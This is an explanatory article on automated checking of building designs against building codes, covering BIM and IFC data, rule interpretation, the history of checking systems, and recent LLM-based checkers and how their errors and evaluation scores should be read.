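# Automated checking of building designs against building codes, and how it fails

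## What does it mean to check a building design against a code?

Automated code checking uses software to compare a building design with the legal rules the building must meet. Architects and engineers produce the design, and a public authority decides whether construction may begin. Both have traditionally compared the drawings with the rules by eye. Researchers have tried to hand part of that work to computers since the 1960s, and cities have been trying AI tools that read permit drawings since 2025. All these systems are built from automated checks, each of which compares a design with one requirement and returns a result.

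### Codes, permits and inspections

A building code sets minimum legal requirements for the design, construction, alteration and maintenance of buildings. Its main purpose is to protect public health, safety and general welfare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025). In the United States, state, local, tribal and territorial governments adopt and enforce their own codes, and only manufactured housing has a single national code.

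Few states or cities write a building code from scratch. *Understanding Building Codes*, from NIST, the US agency that investigates building failures, describes the usual process. Professional bodies write technical standards on subjects such as sprinklers, exit signs and structural steel. The International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit, gathers many of these standards into model codes, which have no legal force. It revises the model codes every three years through public hearings and a final vote of its government members, most of whom are building officials. A state or city then enacts a model code as law, often with changes. California's codes focus more on earthquakes, for example, and Florida's on hurricanes. Two neighbouring cities can therefore apply different limits to the same staircase, so anyone who writes checking software has to know which code, and which edition, applies to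 the site.

Developers, designers and contractors must submit documents that meet the code before they can get a building permit, according to NIBS, the US National Institute of Building Sciences. A licensed professional, the architect or engineer of record, signs or seals the design and takes responsibility for it. The authority, or someone acting for it, then examines the design before issuing the permit, a step called plan review. Inspectors visit during construction. *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking*, a review from New Zealand of some forty years of research, describes checks that continue after construction, through regular audits of the occupied building and up to its demolition.

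Designers can run checking software while they are still drawing. Applicants or authorities can run it before formal plan review, as a pre-screening that neither grants nor refuses a permit. Reviewers can also use it during plan review. None of these checks covers the construction site, where a builder may hang a narrower door than the one in the approved design.

### Prescriptive and functional requirements

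A prescriptive requirement fixes a measurable feature, while a functional requirement states a result and leaves the means open. AECbytes' *CORENET e-PlanCheck*, an account of Singapore's checking system by the building-technology writer Lachmi Khemlani, gives an example of each from the country's rules. An exit corridor must have a clear width of at least 1.5 metres, and a kitchen without mechanical ventilation must have "enough ventilation". A program can check the corridor by measuring the distance between its walls, but it cannot check the kitchen until somebody has decided how much air is enough and how large an opening it must come through.

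New Zealand's building code consists mainly of functional requirements, spread over 35 technical clauses, and designers can meet them in two ways. They can follow an "Acceptable Solution", a set of prescriptive rules that the authorities accept as sufficient, or they can propose an "Alternative Solution" and prove that it complies, usually with calculations or simulations and an outside review of the design. Checking software suits the prescriptive rules. An Alternative Solution may fall outside several of their numerical limits and still be lawful, but a program that checks only those rules will reject it.

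### One door in a building information model

A computer drawing of a door used to be a set of lines and arcs. Greenwood, Lockley and colleagues explain in *Automated compliance checking using building information models* that the user changed the width of the opening by making a line longer or shorter, and that nothing in the file identified the lines as a door. A building information model (BIM) is a three-dimensional digital model whose parts carry data as well as shape. Different programs exchange these models using Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), the open file standard maintained by the international body buildingSMART.

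buildingSMART's *IfcDoor* sets out what the file can hold about one door. The shape may be a finished solid, or a rectangle from which software generates the door with the help of parameters such as the thickness of the frame. The door can also carry a number called OverallWidth. Further properties appear in buildingSMART's *Pset_DoorCommon*: the fire rating, whether the door serves as a fire exit, whether it closes by itself, whether it is accessible to disabled people. Several of these are yes-or-no entries. A "true" under accessibility records that somebody rated the door as accessible under the local code, so a check that reads only this entry tests the designer's own statement and measures nothing.

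The model also records how the door connects to the rest of the building. It links the door to the opening it fills, the opening to its wall, and the door to a part of the building such as a storey. buildingSMART's *IfcRelSpaceBoundary* defines a further link between the door and the room it helps to enclose. A program can use these links to find every door that leads out of a given room.

### The four stages of a check

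The standard account of how such a program works comes from Charles Eastman, a researcher on building models at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, compared five industrial systems that took IFC models as input, and divided checking into rule interpretation, model preparation, execution and reporting. Alnuzha and Bloch (2025), in *The role of machine learning in automated code checking*, still describe these stages as the basis of the most advanced tools, such as the Finnish program Solibri.

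A rule about door width illustrates each stage. The US federal accessibility standard, as reproduced in Corada's *404.2.3 Clear Width*, requires a door opening to have a clear width of at least 32 inches (815 mm). For a swinging door, the width is measured from the face of the door, open at 90 degrees, to the stop, the strip of the frame that the door closes against. The ICC's International Building Code sets the same minimum, and iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2023), an article on door hardware, points out that it applies to doors on escape routes as well as accessible routes.

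Rule interpretation turns the words of a clause into conditions that a computer can test. A first attempt might require every door on an accessible route or an escape route to have a clear width of at least 815 mm. But an opening more than 24 inches deep needs 36 inches of clear width. Nothing may project into the required width below a height of 34 inches, and between heights of 34 and 80 inches a projection may be up to 4 inches. In alterations to existing buildings, the stop on the latch side may intrude by five-eighths of an inch. The program therefore also needs the depth of the opening, the position of any projecting hardware and the type of project. If an analyst leaves one of these out, every later check will repeat the mistake. Solihin and Eastman (2016) estimated in *A knowledge representation approach in BIM rule requirement analysis* that this stage took up to 30% of the time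 needed to implement a rule in Singapore's system. Solihin had managed product development at the company that built the system's platform.

Model preparation puts the design into a form in which the program can find the quantities the rule mentions. IFC has no attribute for a door's clear width. Its OverallWidth attribute is optional and gives the width of the opening in the wall, which has to hold the frame as well as the door leaf, so the program has to calculate the clear width. Even practitioners find these attributes confusing. On buildingSMART's user forum, PepaR asked in *Door* which of five dimensions the matching height attribute meant, and received two different answers. For the width, suppose the opening measures 900 mm, the frame takes up 40 mm on each side, and the open leaf, 45 mm thick, stands in the remaining gap. The clear width is then 900 − 80 − 45 = 775 mm.

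Execution is the step that compares the door's clear width of 775 mm with the required 815 mm, and the door fails. A cruder program that used the 900 mm figure directly would pass it. If the same door had swing-clear hinges, which move the open leaf out of the gap, its clear width would rise to 820 mm and it would meet the rule. However, buildingSMART's standard door properties have no entry for hinge type, and a program that always subtracts the leaf would still reject the door, even though it complies.

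Reporting presents the results to a person. According to the New Zealand review, the output is usually a list of the objects that do not conform. A useful entry for the 775 mm door would give its location, the clause, the width required and the width found. If the list contains only failures, a reader cannot tell which doors passed and which ones the software never tested.

### Right and wrong results

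Any one check has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the design complies with the rule and whether the software passes it.

| | Software accepts | Software rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Design meets the rule** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **Design breaks the rule** | False pass | Correct rejection |

The 775 mm door that the crude program accepted is a false pass, in which the software accepts something that breaks the rule. The door with swing-clear hinges is a false alarm, in which the software rejects something that meets the rule. Technical reports often call these errors false positives and false negatives, but the plain names are clearer because writers differ on whether a pass or a violation is the "positive" result.

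A false alarm takes up someone's time, but it tends to be discovered because a person looks at the rejected item. A false pass isn't listed as a failure, so the builder will build the violation unless a plan reviewer or an inspector catches it.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many violations a program misses. If a building has 200 doors, 10 of them too narrow, and a program rejects 6 of the narrow doors and 12 of the compliant ones, it is right about 184 doors, or 92%. Only 4 of the 182 doors it accepts are too narrow, about 2%, but those 4 are 40% of all the violations in the building. The 40% matters most to anyone who relies on the program to find violations.

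Some results are neither pass nor fail. Ruparathna, Parsamehr and colleagues (2023) list "warning" and "unknown" as possible results. A manual check result leaves the decision to a person, for instance because the model has no usable width for a door. Developers can reduce both false passes and false fails by sending every doubtful case to a person, but that person then has to do most of the work. Counting missing data as a pass instead produces many more false passes.

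Coverage is the share of applicable requirements that the software tests. A tool can measure every door width correctly and still leave all the fire ratings to the reviewer. A vendor's coverage figure may include requirements that the tool only ever flags for a manual check.

### From decision tables to language models

Histories of the field usually begin with Fenves (1966), a paper in which Steven Fenves, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, applied decision tables to the rules of structural design. A decision table lists the conditions that matter and, for each combination of answers, the action that follows. For the door, the table would require a width of 36 inches if the opening is more than 24 inches deep and 32 inches if it is not. Engineers could now examine a written standard as a piece of logic. Fenves took his examples from the specification of the American Institute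 of Steel Construction (AISC), and the institute's research director then hired him to convert the whole document. According to Modern Steel Construction's *Long on Memory* (2012), this work led AISC to restructure the specification in its 1986 and 1989 editions, which made it simpler to use.

In the 1980s and 1990s the work spread from steel to fire safety, insulation and other subjects, mostly through expert systems, which are programs that apply a stored set of rules. New Zealand researchers built one called FireCode in 1987. Australia's national research agency released BCAider in 1991, and it stayed on sale until 2005. These tools went out of date unless someone revised their rules by hand whenever the code changed. Other developers wrote code requirements directly into engineering software, where users could not read them or easily change them. Critics called these programs black boxes.

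Singapore brought automated checking into the permit process. IMDA's *Technology Blueprint for the Local Construction Industry in Place*, a government release from December 1996, announced a program called BP-Expert for early 1997, with six architectural firms as pilot sites. Some later papers, including Greenwood and colleagues', date BP-Expert to 1995, when the government announced the wider program, CORENET. Officials hoped that the private sector would eventually check its own plans and submit only those that needed a waiver. BP-Expert did not succeed. It worked from two-dimensional drawings, could not handle inconsistent data and covered few clauses.

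Its successor, e-PlanCheck, started in September 2000 and worked from building models in IFC. Because plain IFC lacked much of what the code refers to, the developers added a layer of richer objects called FORNAX. An apartment was only a collection of rooms in an IFC file, but the FORNAX object included procedures for finding the apartment's exit door and calculating the distance to it from the farthest point of each room, which Singapore limited to 20 metres. Khemlani, writing during the pilot projects, still expected that agency experts would have to settle the finer points of compliance.

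Norway, Australia and New York City tried out systems on the same platform as Singapore's, which Greenwood and colleagues still counted as the only one in operation around 2010. Australia's later DesignCheck, announced in 2006, never reached commercial use. That year the International Code Council also produced SMARTcodes, official versions of some of its codes with tags that software could read. With these, the publisher of the rules would have interpreted them instead of the software company, but funding ran out in 2010.

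With machine learning, researchers train a model on passages that experts have already interpreted instead of programming each condition by hand. Alnuzha and Bloch reviewed 71 publications of this kind and found that over 60% dealt with reading regulations. They also found that training data was scarce and that learned models introduce uncertainty into decisions that permits depend on.

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read and write both prose and computer code, removes the need for much of that preparation. It can take a clause in ordinary English and write a check for it, or apply the clause directly to a description of the design, without training on that particular building code. Singapore's team kept a document for each clause, with diagrams, assumptions and a record of who approved the interpretation. When an LLM interprets the clause during the check,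 no such document exists unless the tool's developers make the model produce one.

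## How does a written rule become a check that a computer can run?

For most of the field's history, programmers interpreted the rules and wrote each condition by hand. Some teams have instead asked building-code experts to tag the text or restate it as logic, and others have built software that extracts the conditions from the text. Since 2023, researchers have also asked LLMs to write the checking program.

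Even a very simple rule can be turned into a check in more than one way. Suppose a code requires each parking bay to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes four reasonable ways for a program to measure a bay, and they can give different results on whether the same bay complies.

### Which rules are easy to check?

In 2015 Solihin and Eastman sorted building rules by what a program needs in order to test them. Zhang and El-Gohary, in *BIM, NLP, and AI for Automated Compliance Checking*, list the four classes. With familiar rules as illustrations, they look like this:

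| What the program needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Data that the model already holds | The fire rating of a door |
| A value calculated from that data | The clear width of a door |
| Structures that the model does not contain | The distance from the farthest point of an apartment to its exit door |
| A proof that the design works | An Alternative Solution in New Zealand |

Programs handle the rules in the first two rows well. Rules in the third row need something like Singapore's FORNAX objects, which added the missing structures to the building model. For rules in the last row, the designer has to supply an argument, and a person usually has to judge it.

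The wording of a rule can make it harder to turn into a check than its class suggests, because many sentences in a code can't be understood on their own. *CODE-ACCORD* (Hettiarachchi, Dridi and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,459 sentences that state rules from the building regulations of England and Finland. Only 1,246 of them, or 28%, could be understood without another clause, another document or an undefined concept (26% for England and 37% for Finland). The count leaves out tables, figures and four English documents whose layout was too complicated to process.

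Fuchs and Amor, in *Natural Language Processing for Building Code Interpretation*, report a more encouraging result from a study of American code sentences, which found that about 60% were simple requirements that a computer could process fairly easily. But the study sorted sentences mainly by length and structure, and a short, simple sentence can still depend on a definition forty pages earlier.

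### Rules written by hand

Zhang and El-Gohary classify most commercial and government-funded checkers as black boxes, meaning that users cannot see the rules. Their examples include COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's program for checking commercial buildings against energy codes, and Singapore's e-PlanCheck.

Solibri gives its users more control through templates. Each template contains the general procedure for one kind of check, and the user fills in the details. For the parking rule, a user would look for a template that compares an object's size with a minimum, specify which objects are parking bays, and enter 2.4 and 4.8. A complicated requirement with several conditions and exceptions can take 30 minutes or more to enter. At 30 minutes each, a standard with 200 such rules would take 100 hours, and New Zealand alone has over 600 codes and standards that may apply to a building.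 The user also sees only part of how a template works, so they may not know how it measures the bay.

Some researchers have designed programming languages for building rules. One resembles a database query language, and another lets users draw the logic as a diagram. These languages make the whole rule visible, but only to people who have learned them. Anand and colleagues see a general problem in which the expert who understands a rule's purpose often cannot read the code, and the programmer may not be able to judge whether the code achieves that purpose.

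### Marked-up text and logic rules

One way around this problem is to have the expert tag the text itself. SMARTcodes, the International Code Council's project, used four tags: requirement, applicability, selection and exception (RASE). In the American accessibility rule for doors, an expert would tag "door openings" as the applicability, the clear width of 32 inches as the requirement, and the allowance for the door stop in alterations as an exception. The selection tag marks alternative cases that a clause covers. The tags are easy to review because anyone can compare them with the official text. However, reviewers usually can't see the software that turns the tags into a test, and the tags don't specify how to measure anything.

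France's building research centre, CSTB, asked its experts to restate the rules instead. *Towards French Smart Building Code* (Bus, Roxin and colleagues, 2019) describes how working groups turned about a dozen regulations on fire safety and accessibility into roughly one hundred statements of the form "IF ... THEN NON-COMPLIANT". Programmers then translated each statement into a query, which searches a database and returns every item that matches. The database described the building in many short facts, such as "this wall has this fire rating". A shared vocabulary linked the experts' terms to the IFC file. For example, it defined "highest storey" as the storey with the greatest elevation.

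The statements are short enough for both the experts and the programmers to read, but a mistake can still get through. French rules require a free space of 0.8 m by 1 m on the left or the right of a toilet. The program places an invisible box of that size on each side and looks for objects that overlap it. As Bus and colleagues describe the query, it returns every toilet with at least one obstructed box. It would therefore report a violation for a toilet with a wall on its left and clear floor on its right, even though that toilet meets the rule. The query should return a toilet only when both boxes are obstructed. If the program runs as the paper describes, it will raise a false alarm for many ordinary toilets. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If a rule required both sides to be clear and the query reported only toilets with both sides blocked, it would wrongly pass every toilet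 with only one blocked side.

The French program also simplifies shapes by replacing most objects with bounding boxes, the smallest box that encloses each one. Bus and colleagues found that this is enough for most rules, but it gives wrong results for a corridor whose branches have different widths.

### SNACC: extracting the logic from the sentence

Jiansong Zhang and Nora El-Gohary tried to automate the whole process in SNACC, a system they published in 2017. The software first labels each word's part of speech and looks up the building terms in a stored vocabulary. Hand-written patterns then pick out the parts of the requirement. In "each bay shall be at least 2.4 m wide", they would find the subject (bay), the property (width), the comparison (at least), the quantity (2.4) and the unit (metres). Further rules assemble these parts into a logical statement, such as "if something is a bay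 and its width is less than 2.4 m, it does not comply". The software converts the building model into facts of the same form, matches the code's terms with the model's, and uses a logic program to find violations.

Zhang and El-Gohary tested SNACC on one building, using only chapter 19 of the 2009 International Building Code, which covers concrete. The building contained 79 violations. SNACC flagged 98.7% of them (its recall), and 87.6% of its flags were real violations (its precision). These figures are consistent with 78 violations found, one missed and 11 false alarms. That is a good balance of errors for a safety check, but one building is too few to judge how the system would do on the rest of the code.

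The patterns took a lot of work. In an earlier experiment, the same two researchers used about 53 conversion rules to turn the main parts of the requirements into logic, with an F-measure (a score that combines recall and precision) of 93.8%. Handling restrictions and exceptions as well took 297 rules and raised the score to 98.6%. A new type of document means testing all the rules again and probably adding more. A similar system for energy codes reached 88% on 24 violations, and its errors came mainly from matching the code's terms to the model's.

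Fuchs and Amor reviewed 41 papers on language processing for building codes, published from 2000 to 2020. None of the systems could process tables or figures, and few handled requirements without numbers. Most treated each clause separately, so they lost the definitions and restrictions it inherits from the clauses above it. The test sets were often small, and one study used just 30 sentences.

### Asking an LLM to write the program

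In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025), Madireddy, Kim and colleagues had LLMs write checks without hand-written patterns. They selected 12 rules, mostly from the International Residential Code, and asked for scripts that would run inside Revit, a widely used design program. When a script crashed, they sent the error message back and asked for a correction. On the five rules they used to compare eight models, ChatGPT 4.0 needed 6.8 corrections per rule on average, and Grok needed 0.6.

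The "success rate" was 13% for ChatGPT and 77% for Grok, but it measures only the share of attempts that ran without an error, so a script that gives the wrong verdict can still count as a success. The first rule, for example, sets a minimum width of 36 inches for "the required exit" of a house. The script checked every door in the house instead of only the required exit, and reported that five complied and nine did not. Two of the nine were about 16 inches wide, so they were presumably cupboard doors. The bedroom doors on the list were also false alarms, and the mistake produced no error message. Today's models write far more reliable code, but running without an error is still weak evidence that a check is correct.

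Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, trained an LLM to turn a written rule into the skeleton of a script, meaning the names of its components and the way they nest. For their system, P4IR, they started with working scripts that programmers had written for Singapore's rules on subjects such as fire safety, drainage and sanitation. They reduced each script to its skeleton, which gave them 732 pairs of a rule and a skeleton, 664 for training and 68 for testing. They chose skeletons because an LLM that writes full scripts is more likely to invent plausible but incorrect code, and a programmer can fill in the details afterwards.

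In training, a small open model, Mistral 7B, first learned to imitate the example skeletons. It then wrote 16 skeletons for each rule, and the training pushed it towards the highest-scoring ones. The main score is the number of components that the model's skeleton shares with the programmers' version, divided by the number that appear in either. If the programmers used A, B and C and the model writes A, B and D, they share two of four components, so the score is 0.5. Shi and colleagues also penalised invalid code and very short answers. Without these penalties, the model ended up writing malformed code and single empty functions.

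The second stage reduced the average number of edits needed to turn a skeleton into the programmers' version from 29.2 to 23.0. P4IR also outscored five larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which saw only one or two examples with each rule. That comparison favours P4IR because the scores depend heavily on choosing the same names as the Singapore programmers. In one case the model wrote "CheckRuleWidth" where the programmers had "GetLinkwayWidth", and Shi and colleagues accept that the two do the same job. Some test pairs also share rule text or skeletons with the training pairs.

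The "false positives" that the paper reports reducing significantly are unnecessary functions in a skeleton, not wrong verdicts on buildings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they rewarded structure and did not test whether the finished checks work. Even if a skeleton matches the programmers' version exactly, the finished program can still compare a parking bay with 2.3 m instead of 2.4 m. P4IR may well save programmers time, but the study did not measure that either.

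### ARCHER and the parking bay

Anand and colleagues judge a program by its verdicts. Their system, ARCHER, needs two things from human experts. One is a written interpretation of the rule, drawn as a flow chart. The other is a set of building models in which the experts have given each relevant object its correct result. For the parking rule, the flow chart runs as follows:

1. Find the objects that the designer has labelled as car parking bays. If an object has a label that the program does not recognise, return ALERT.
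2. Read the name of the storey that holds the bay. If the name is invalid, return ALERT.
3. If the bay is on level 1 or above, return NA, because this rule does not apply there.
4. Measure the bay, and take the longer side as its length and the shorter side as its width.
5. If either side is 10 m or more, return MANUAL_CHECK.
6. If the length is at least 4.8 m and the width is at least 2.4 m, return PASS. Otherwise return FAIL.

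PASS and NA require no action from the designer. FAIL means that the design has to change, while ALERT means that the model has a gap or an error that somebody must correct before the check can run. MANUAL_CHECK sends the bay to a person, here because a bay longer than 10 m is more likely to be a modelling mistake than a real bay. The program checks length before width, so it sends a bay 12 m long and 2 m wide to a person instead of failing it for being narrower than 2.4 m.

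Step 4 contains only the word "measure", and the flow chart leaves the method to the program. Anand and colleagues compare four candidates. A program can read the width and length that the designer recorded as properties of the bay. It can read the properties and turn to the shape only when they are missing. It can project the shape onto the floor and measure that footprint. Or it can draw the smallest rectangle that contains the bay and measure the rectangle. They judged each method against five kinds of bay:

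| Kind of bay | Recorded properties | Properties, then shape | Footprint | Smallest rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle with correct properties | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Properties out of date | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Painted lines that enclose no area | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Skewed or not rectangular | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Column standing inside the bay | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

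Some of these errors are false passes. If a designer draws a bay 2.4 m wide, records that width, and later narrows the bay to 2.3 m without updating the record, both methods that start from the properties will pass it. The fourth method can wrongly pass a slanted bay. If the bay is a parallelogram whose long sides are 4.0 m long and 2.4 m apart, with ends at 60 degrees to those sides, the smallest rectangle around it measures 2.4 m by about 5.4 m, so the bay passes even though its sides are 80 cm too short. All four methods measure the bay as if the column were not there, so none of them measures the space that a car can use.

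A more exact rule would create a different problem. The code could specify the smallest rectangle around a projected footprint, but car park experts may not be able to tell whether that is what they want. Anand and colleagues also argue that no fixed procedure can be right for every model, because designers can draw the same physical space in an unlimited number of ways. They therefore accept "manual check" as a valid result and don't try to eliminate it.

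ARCHER writes its programs in a loop, in which one LLM agent plans, another writes the Python code, and a third runs the code on a training building model and compares the results with the experts'. The loop stops when every result matches, or after 30 rounds. The finished program then runs on a different building model, which contains new objects and usually some deliberately awkward ones. For the parking rule, the awkward case is a bay on a floor that slopes at 25 degrees. The bay is 5.05 m long but measures only about 4.6 m on a flat plan, so a program that uses the plan length will wrongly reject it.

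### How well did ARCHER do?

The test covered ten rules, with 245 labelled objects for training and 270 for testing. The rules dealt with subjects including parking bays, stairs, door heights, sewers, trees and escape routes. Anand and colleagues say they derived the rules from real codes, but describe them as hypothetical in an appendix.

The experiment compared six set-ups. In the simplest, an LLM wrote the program from the rule alone and never ran it on a building. The second let the LLM run the program on the training model, and the third also showed it how well its results matched the experts'. The fourth added a planning step. The last two divided the work among the three agents. In one, another LLM decided which agent acted next, and the other used ARCHER's fixed loop. Across four LLMs, the mean score rose from 0.47 in the simplest set-up to 0.85 with ARCHER.

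Scores with ARCHER varied widely around the mean. GPT-5.5 scored 0.976, DeepSeek-v4-flash 0.954 and GPT-5.4 Mini about 0.91, while GPT-OSS-120B, running in a compressed form on a single small machine, scored only 0.556. GPT-OSS-120B also did worse when it could see its own scores but had no help from the other agents, falling from 0.48 to 0.17.

The team's score, union accuracy, is the number of objects for which the program and the experts give the same result, divided by the number for which either gives any result. Suppose the experts label four bays as pass, pass, fail and fail. The program agrees on the first three but gives no result for the fourth, because a column interfered with its measurement. None of its results is wrong, but it scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. If it also gave a result for the column, which the experts did not label, it would score 3 out of 5. Counting skipped objects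 against the program is sensible, because a program that silently skips an object may leave a violation in the building.

The headline score gives each of the ten rules equal weight, however many objects it covers. The door height rule had only seven test objects, so one mistake lowers its score by 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores on the individual rules are consistent with 267 correct results out of 270, plus one result for an object that should not have had one. That is impressive, but the test is small. Union accuracy also counts a false pass the same as a false alarm or an unreported missing label, so a city can't use the published scores to work out how many violations would get through.

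The paper is also unclear about how the team chose which version of each program to score. According to the pseudocode, the loop keeps the last version and has no access to the test model. But a formula elsewhere in the paper defines the chosen program as the one that agrees best with the experts on the test model, and the results are for "the best-scoring checkpoint", with no mention of which data was used to pick it. If the team did choose on the test data, the scores are too high, since the best of up to 30 versions will usually beat a typical one. This would also favour the set-ups that produce many versions, including ARCHER, over the simplest one. Anand and colleagues promise to release their code on publication, which should show how they chose.

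The average score across all set-ups and models was 0.80 for the parking rule, 0.60 for finding a legal escape route and 0.49 for tracing which manholes a sewer line connects. This fits Solihin and Eastman's classes, since the two harder rules depend on connections that the program has to work out. The expensive rules did not always have the lowest scores. GPT-5.5 wrote a perfect checker for the clear width of stairs, but it cost $24.35, while the program for motorcycle bays cost 57 cents.

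Anand and colleagues print the full motorcycle program, almost 400 lines of code in which an LLM made many small decisions. The rule requires bays of at least 1.2 m by 2.5 m, but the program allows a tolerance of 5 mm, so it would pass a bay 1.196 m wide and report that it meets the minimum size. Engineers often allow such tolerances to absorb rounding, but an LLM chose this one. The program also measures each bay on a flat plan, so it would understate the length of a sloping bay, the same error that the test for car bays is designed to catch. If a designer labels a motorcycle bay as a tree, the program skips the bay because of its label and gives no result.

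The team acknowledges several limits. Experts have to write the interpretation and label the models, and the quoted costs leave out their time. ARCHER's results depend on experts getting both right, and nobody has yet studied how reliably they do. People who can't program can check the flow chart and the results but not the code. ARCHER also treats each rule separately, so it will not detect when two rules conflict or when one changes the meaning of another. When a program scores below 1.0, it can be hard to tell whether the interpretation, the labels or the code is wrong.

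### Letting an LLM call a fixed rule engine

An LLM can also pass the question to a program that already contains the rule. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this with COMcheck at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Automatic Building Code Review*. They asked how much lighting power a 500-square-metre bank may use under the 2022 edition of ASHRAE Standard 90.1, a widely used American energy standard.

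In one setup, software found relevant passages of the standard and an LLM answered from them. Different LLMs gave different answers, including the correct one, 3,019 watts, and 5,400, 5,500 and 7,585 watts. The standard has more than one table of lighting limits, and the larger models often used an appendix meant for a different kind of calculation. Wan and colleagues suspect that examples from that appendix are more common online, and so in the models' training data.

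In the other arrangement, the LLM only identified the floor area, building type and edition of the standard. COMcheck then calculated the limit from these inputs and returned 3,019 watts every time. Using a fixed engine removes variation in how the rule is read, though this demonstration covered only one question and did not measure error rates. The LLM can still get the inputs wrong. If it entered the bank as a shop, COMcheck would consistently calculate the limit for a shop.

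Even converting units can change the result of a check. ASHRAE publishes Standard 90.1 in American and metric versions, and the two do not always match exactly. Wan and colleagues point out that a limit of 25,000 square feet in one appears as 2,300 square metres in the other, although 25,000 square feet is about 2,323 square metres. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore over the metric limit but, at about 24,865 square feet, under the American one. The LLM in the study only converted the number, so it would have treated this building as under the metric limit. Wan and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

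The engine can check only the rules that its developers have encoded, so requirements without numbers, or ones that nobody has programmed, need another method. COMcheck's users also cannot see how it interprets the standard.

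## How does the software know what the building looks like?

COMcheck returned the right lighting limit for the bank because it received the right floor area and building type. Every check depends on facts like these, which the software takes from a building model or from drawings. A designer's mistake in either can produce a wrong result even if the software applies the code correctly.

### Errors in building models

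A property in the model may be empty, or it may be out of date, for example because a designer narrowed a parking bay without changing its recorded width. An object may also have the wrong type. If a designer draws a ramp as a sloping floor slab, the building looks right on the screen, but a check on ramp gradients will not test it.

Other facts are not in the file, so the program has to work them out. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps behind a fire rule on exit doors. The program finds the room that the door serves and reads its area and use. It looks up the code's figure for floor area per person in rooms of that use, then divides the room's area by that figure to estimate the number of occupants. It uses that number to look up how many exits the room needs and how wide they must be.

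One of their examples is a room of 80 square metres under the rules for warehouses. The code assumes one person per 30 square metres, so the room holds three people and a single door 750 mm wide is enough. For a restaurant, the code assumes one person per square metre and requires two exits for 31 people or more. If the room is really a restaurant but the designer has left its use as storage, the program will calculate three occupants instead of 80 and pass a room with one exit, even if every dimension in the model is correct.

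Checking escape routes takes even more steps. The program has to work out which rooms each door connects, join them into a network and measure the shortest way out. If the model lacks the link between a door and a room, the program may find no route and reject a building that has one. It may also measure a route that passes through a partition the designer left out of the model.

A fire compartment is a part of a building enclosed by fire-resisting walls and floors, so its size depends on the rating of every wall around it. Suppose a code limits compartments to 1,000 square metres, and a wall divides a floor of 1,600 square metres in half. If the wall is fire-resisting but its rating is blank in the model, the program finds one compartment of 1,600 square metres and raises a false alarm. If the wall is an ordinary partition but the model gives it a fire rating, the program finds two compartments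 of 800 square metres and wrongly passes the floor.

### A test on fire rules

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues tested how well LLMs can follow such chains. They wrote 679 questions about five IFC models: two apartment buildings, a dormitory, an office building and a factory. Some questions were about the contents of the fire code or the size it requires for a particular door. Others were about a fact in the IFC model, or whether a stair or door complies.

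One system divides the work among five LLM agents. The first interprets the question, and two others fetch code clauses and building data. A fourth adds each new fact to a graph, which links a door to its room, and the room to its area and number of occupants. When this agent decides that the graph has enough information to answer the question, the fifth writes the answer.

With the model DeepSeek-3.2, the system answered 80.1% of questions fully correctly and scored 84.3% with half marks for partly correct answers. It did worse on the 137 questions about compliance, answering 75.2% fully correctly, 13.9% (19 questions) wrongly, and the rest partly correctly. The paper doesn't report how many of the 19 wrong answers were false passes.

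The functions for measuring the building made the largest difference. When the same LLM could only fetch rule text and basic properties, it answered none of the compliance questions fully correctly. A single agent with the full set of geometric functions reached 66.4%, so the other four agents and the graph added about nine points. On a subset of the compliance questions, the system answered 80% fully correctly with DeepSeek-3.2 and 43.3% with the older GPT-4o, so a model from late 2026 would probably do better than either.

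Some errors are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. In one case the system failed to fetch a room's area and replied that it could not calculate the required door width, so the user could at least tell that something was missing. In another, a user asked which fire compartments were on the first floor, and the system picked the ones whose names began with "1-", although the file records which storey contains each compartment. This shortcut fails if a designer uses a different naming scheme, and nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake. The compliance answers earned a perfect average score for explaining their reasoning clearly, but a quarter of them were not fully correct, so a clear explanation is a poor guide to whether the result is right.

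Xiao and colleagues took their five models from public sources and cleaned them up to make them consistent and complete, so their scores don't reflect most of the errors that designers introduce. The system also relies on dimensions that the file stores as data. If a file describes a stair only as a mesh of small surfaces, somebody has to extract the stair's width before the system can use it.

### Making designers supply the data

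An authority can refuse models that lack the data its checks need. It can write its data requirements in buildingSMART's Information Delivery Specification (IDS), a file format that lets software test models against them. An IDS file can require that every door has a fire rating and that the rating comes from a fixed list. Software finds the blank fields before any code check runs, and the designer has to fill them in.

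This gets rid of missing values but not wrong ones. *Pano2BIM* (2026), a paper on generating building models from a floor plan and a single 360-degree photograph, separates three levels of testing. The lowest checks that the file has the right format and the required fields. The next checks that the model is internally consistent, so that no cupboard stands in the swing of a door. The highest checks that the model matches the real room, which requires an independent measurement such as a laser scan. A model can pass one level and fail the next. For example, if the software assumes the wrong camera height, it scales every object on the floor by the same wrong factor, and the model is still consistent.

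Before construction there is no room to scan, so plan review has to rely on the lower two levels. A required field can make missing information much harder to detect, because a designer who has not yet chosen a door must still enter a fire rating to submit the model, and may guess. It would be safer for the format to accept "not yet decided" as a value, and for the software to flag those doors for a person to check.

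### What a drawing leaves out

Most applicants still submit drawings, usually as PDF files. In the designer's original file, every line belongs to a named layer, such as outlines, reinforcement or dimensions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CivilCADBench* that printing discards the layers, so the printed sheet looks the same even if the designer puts every reinforcing bar on the wrong layer.

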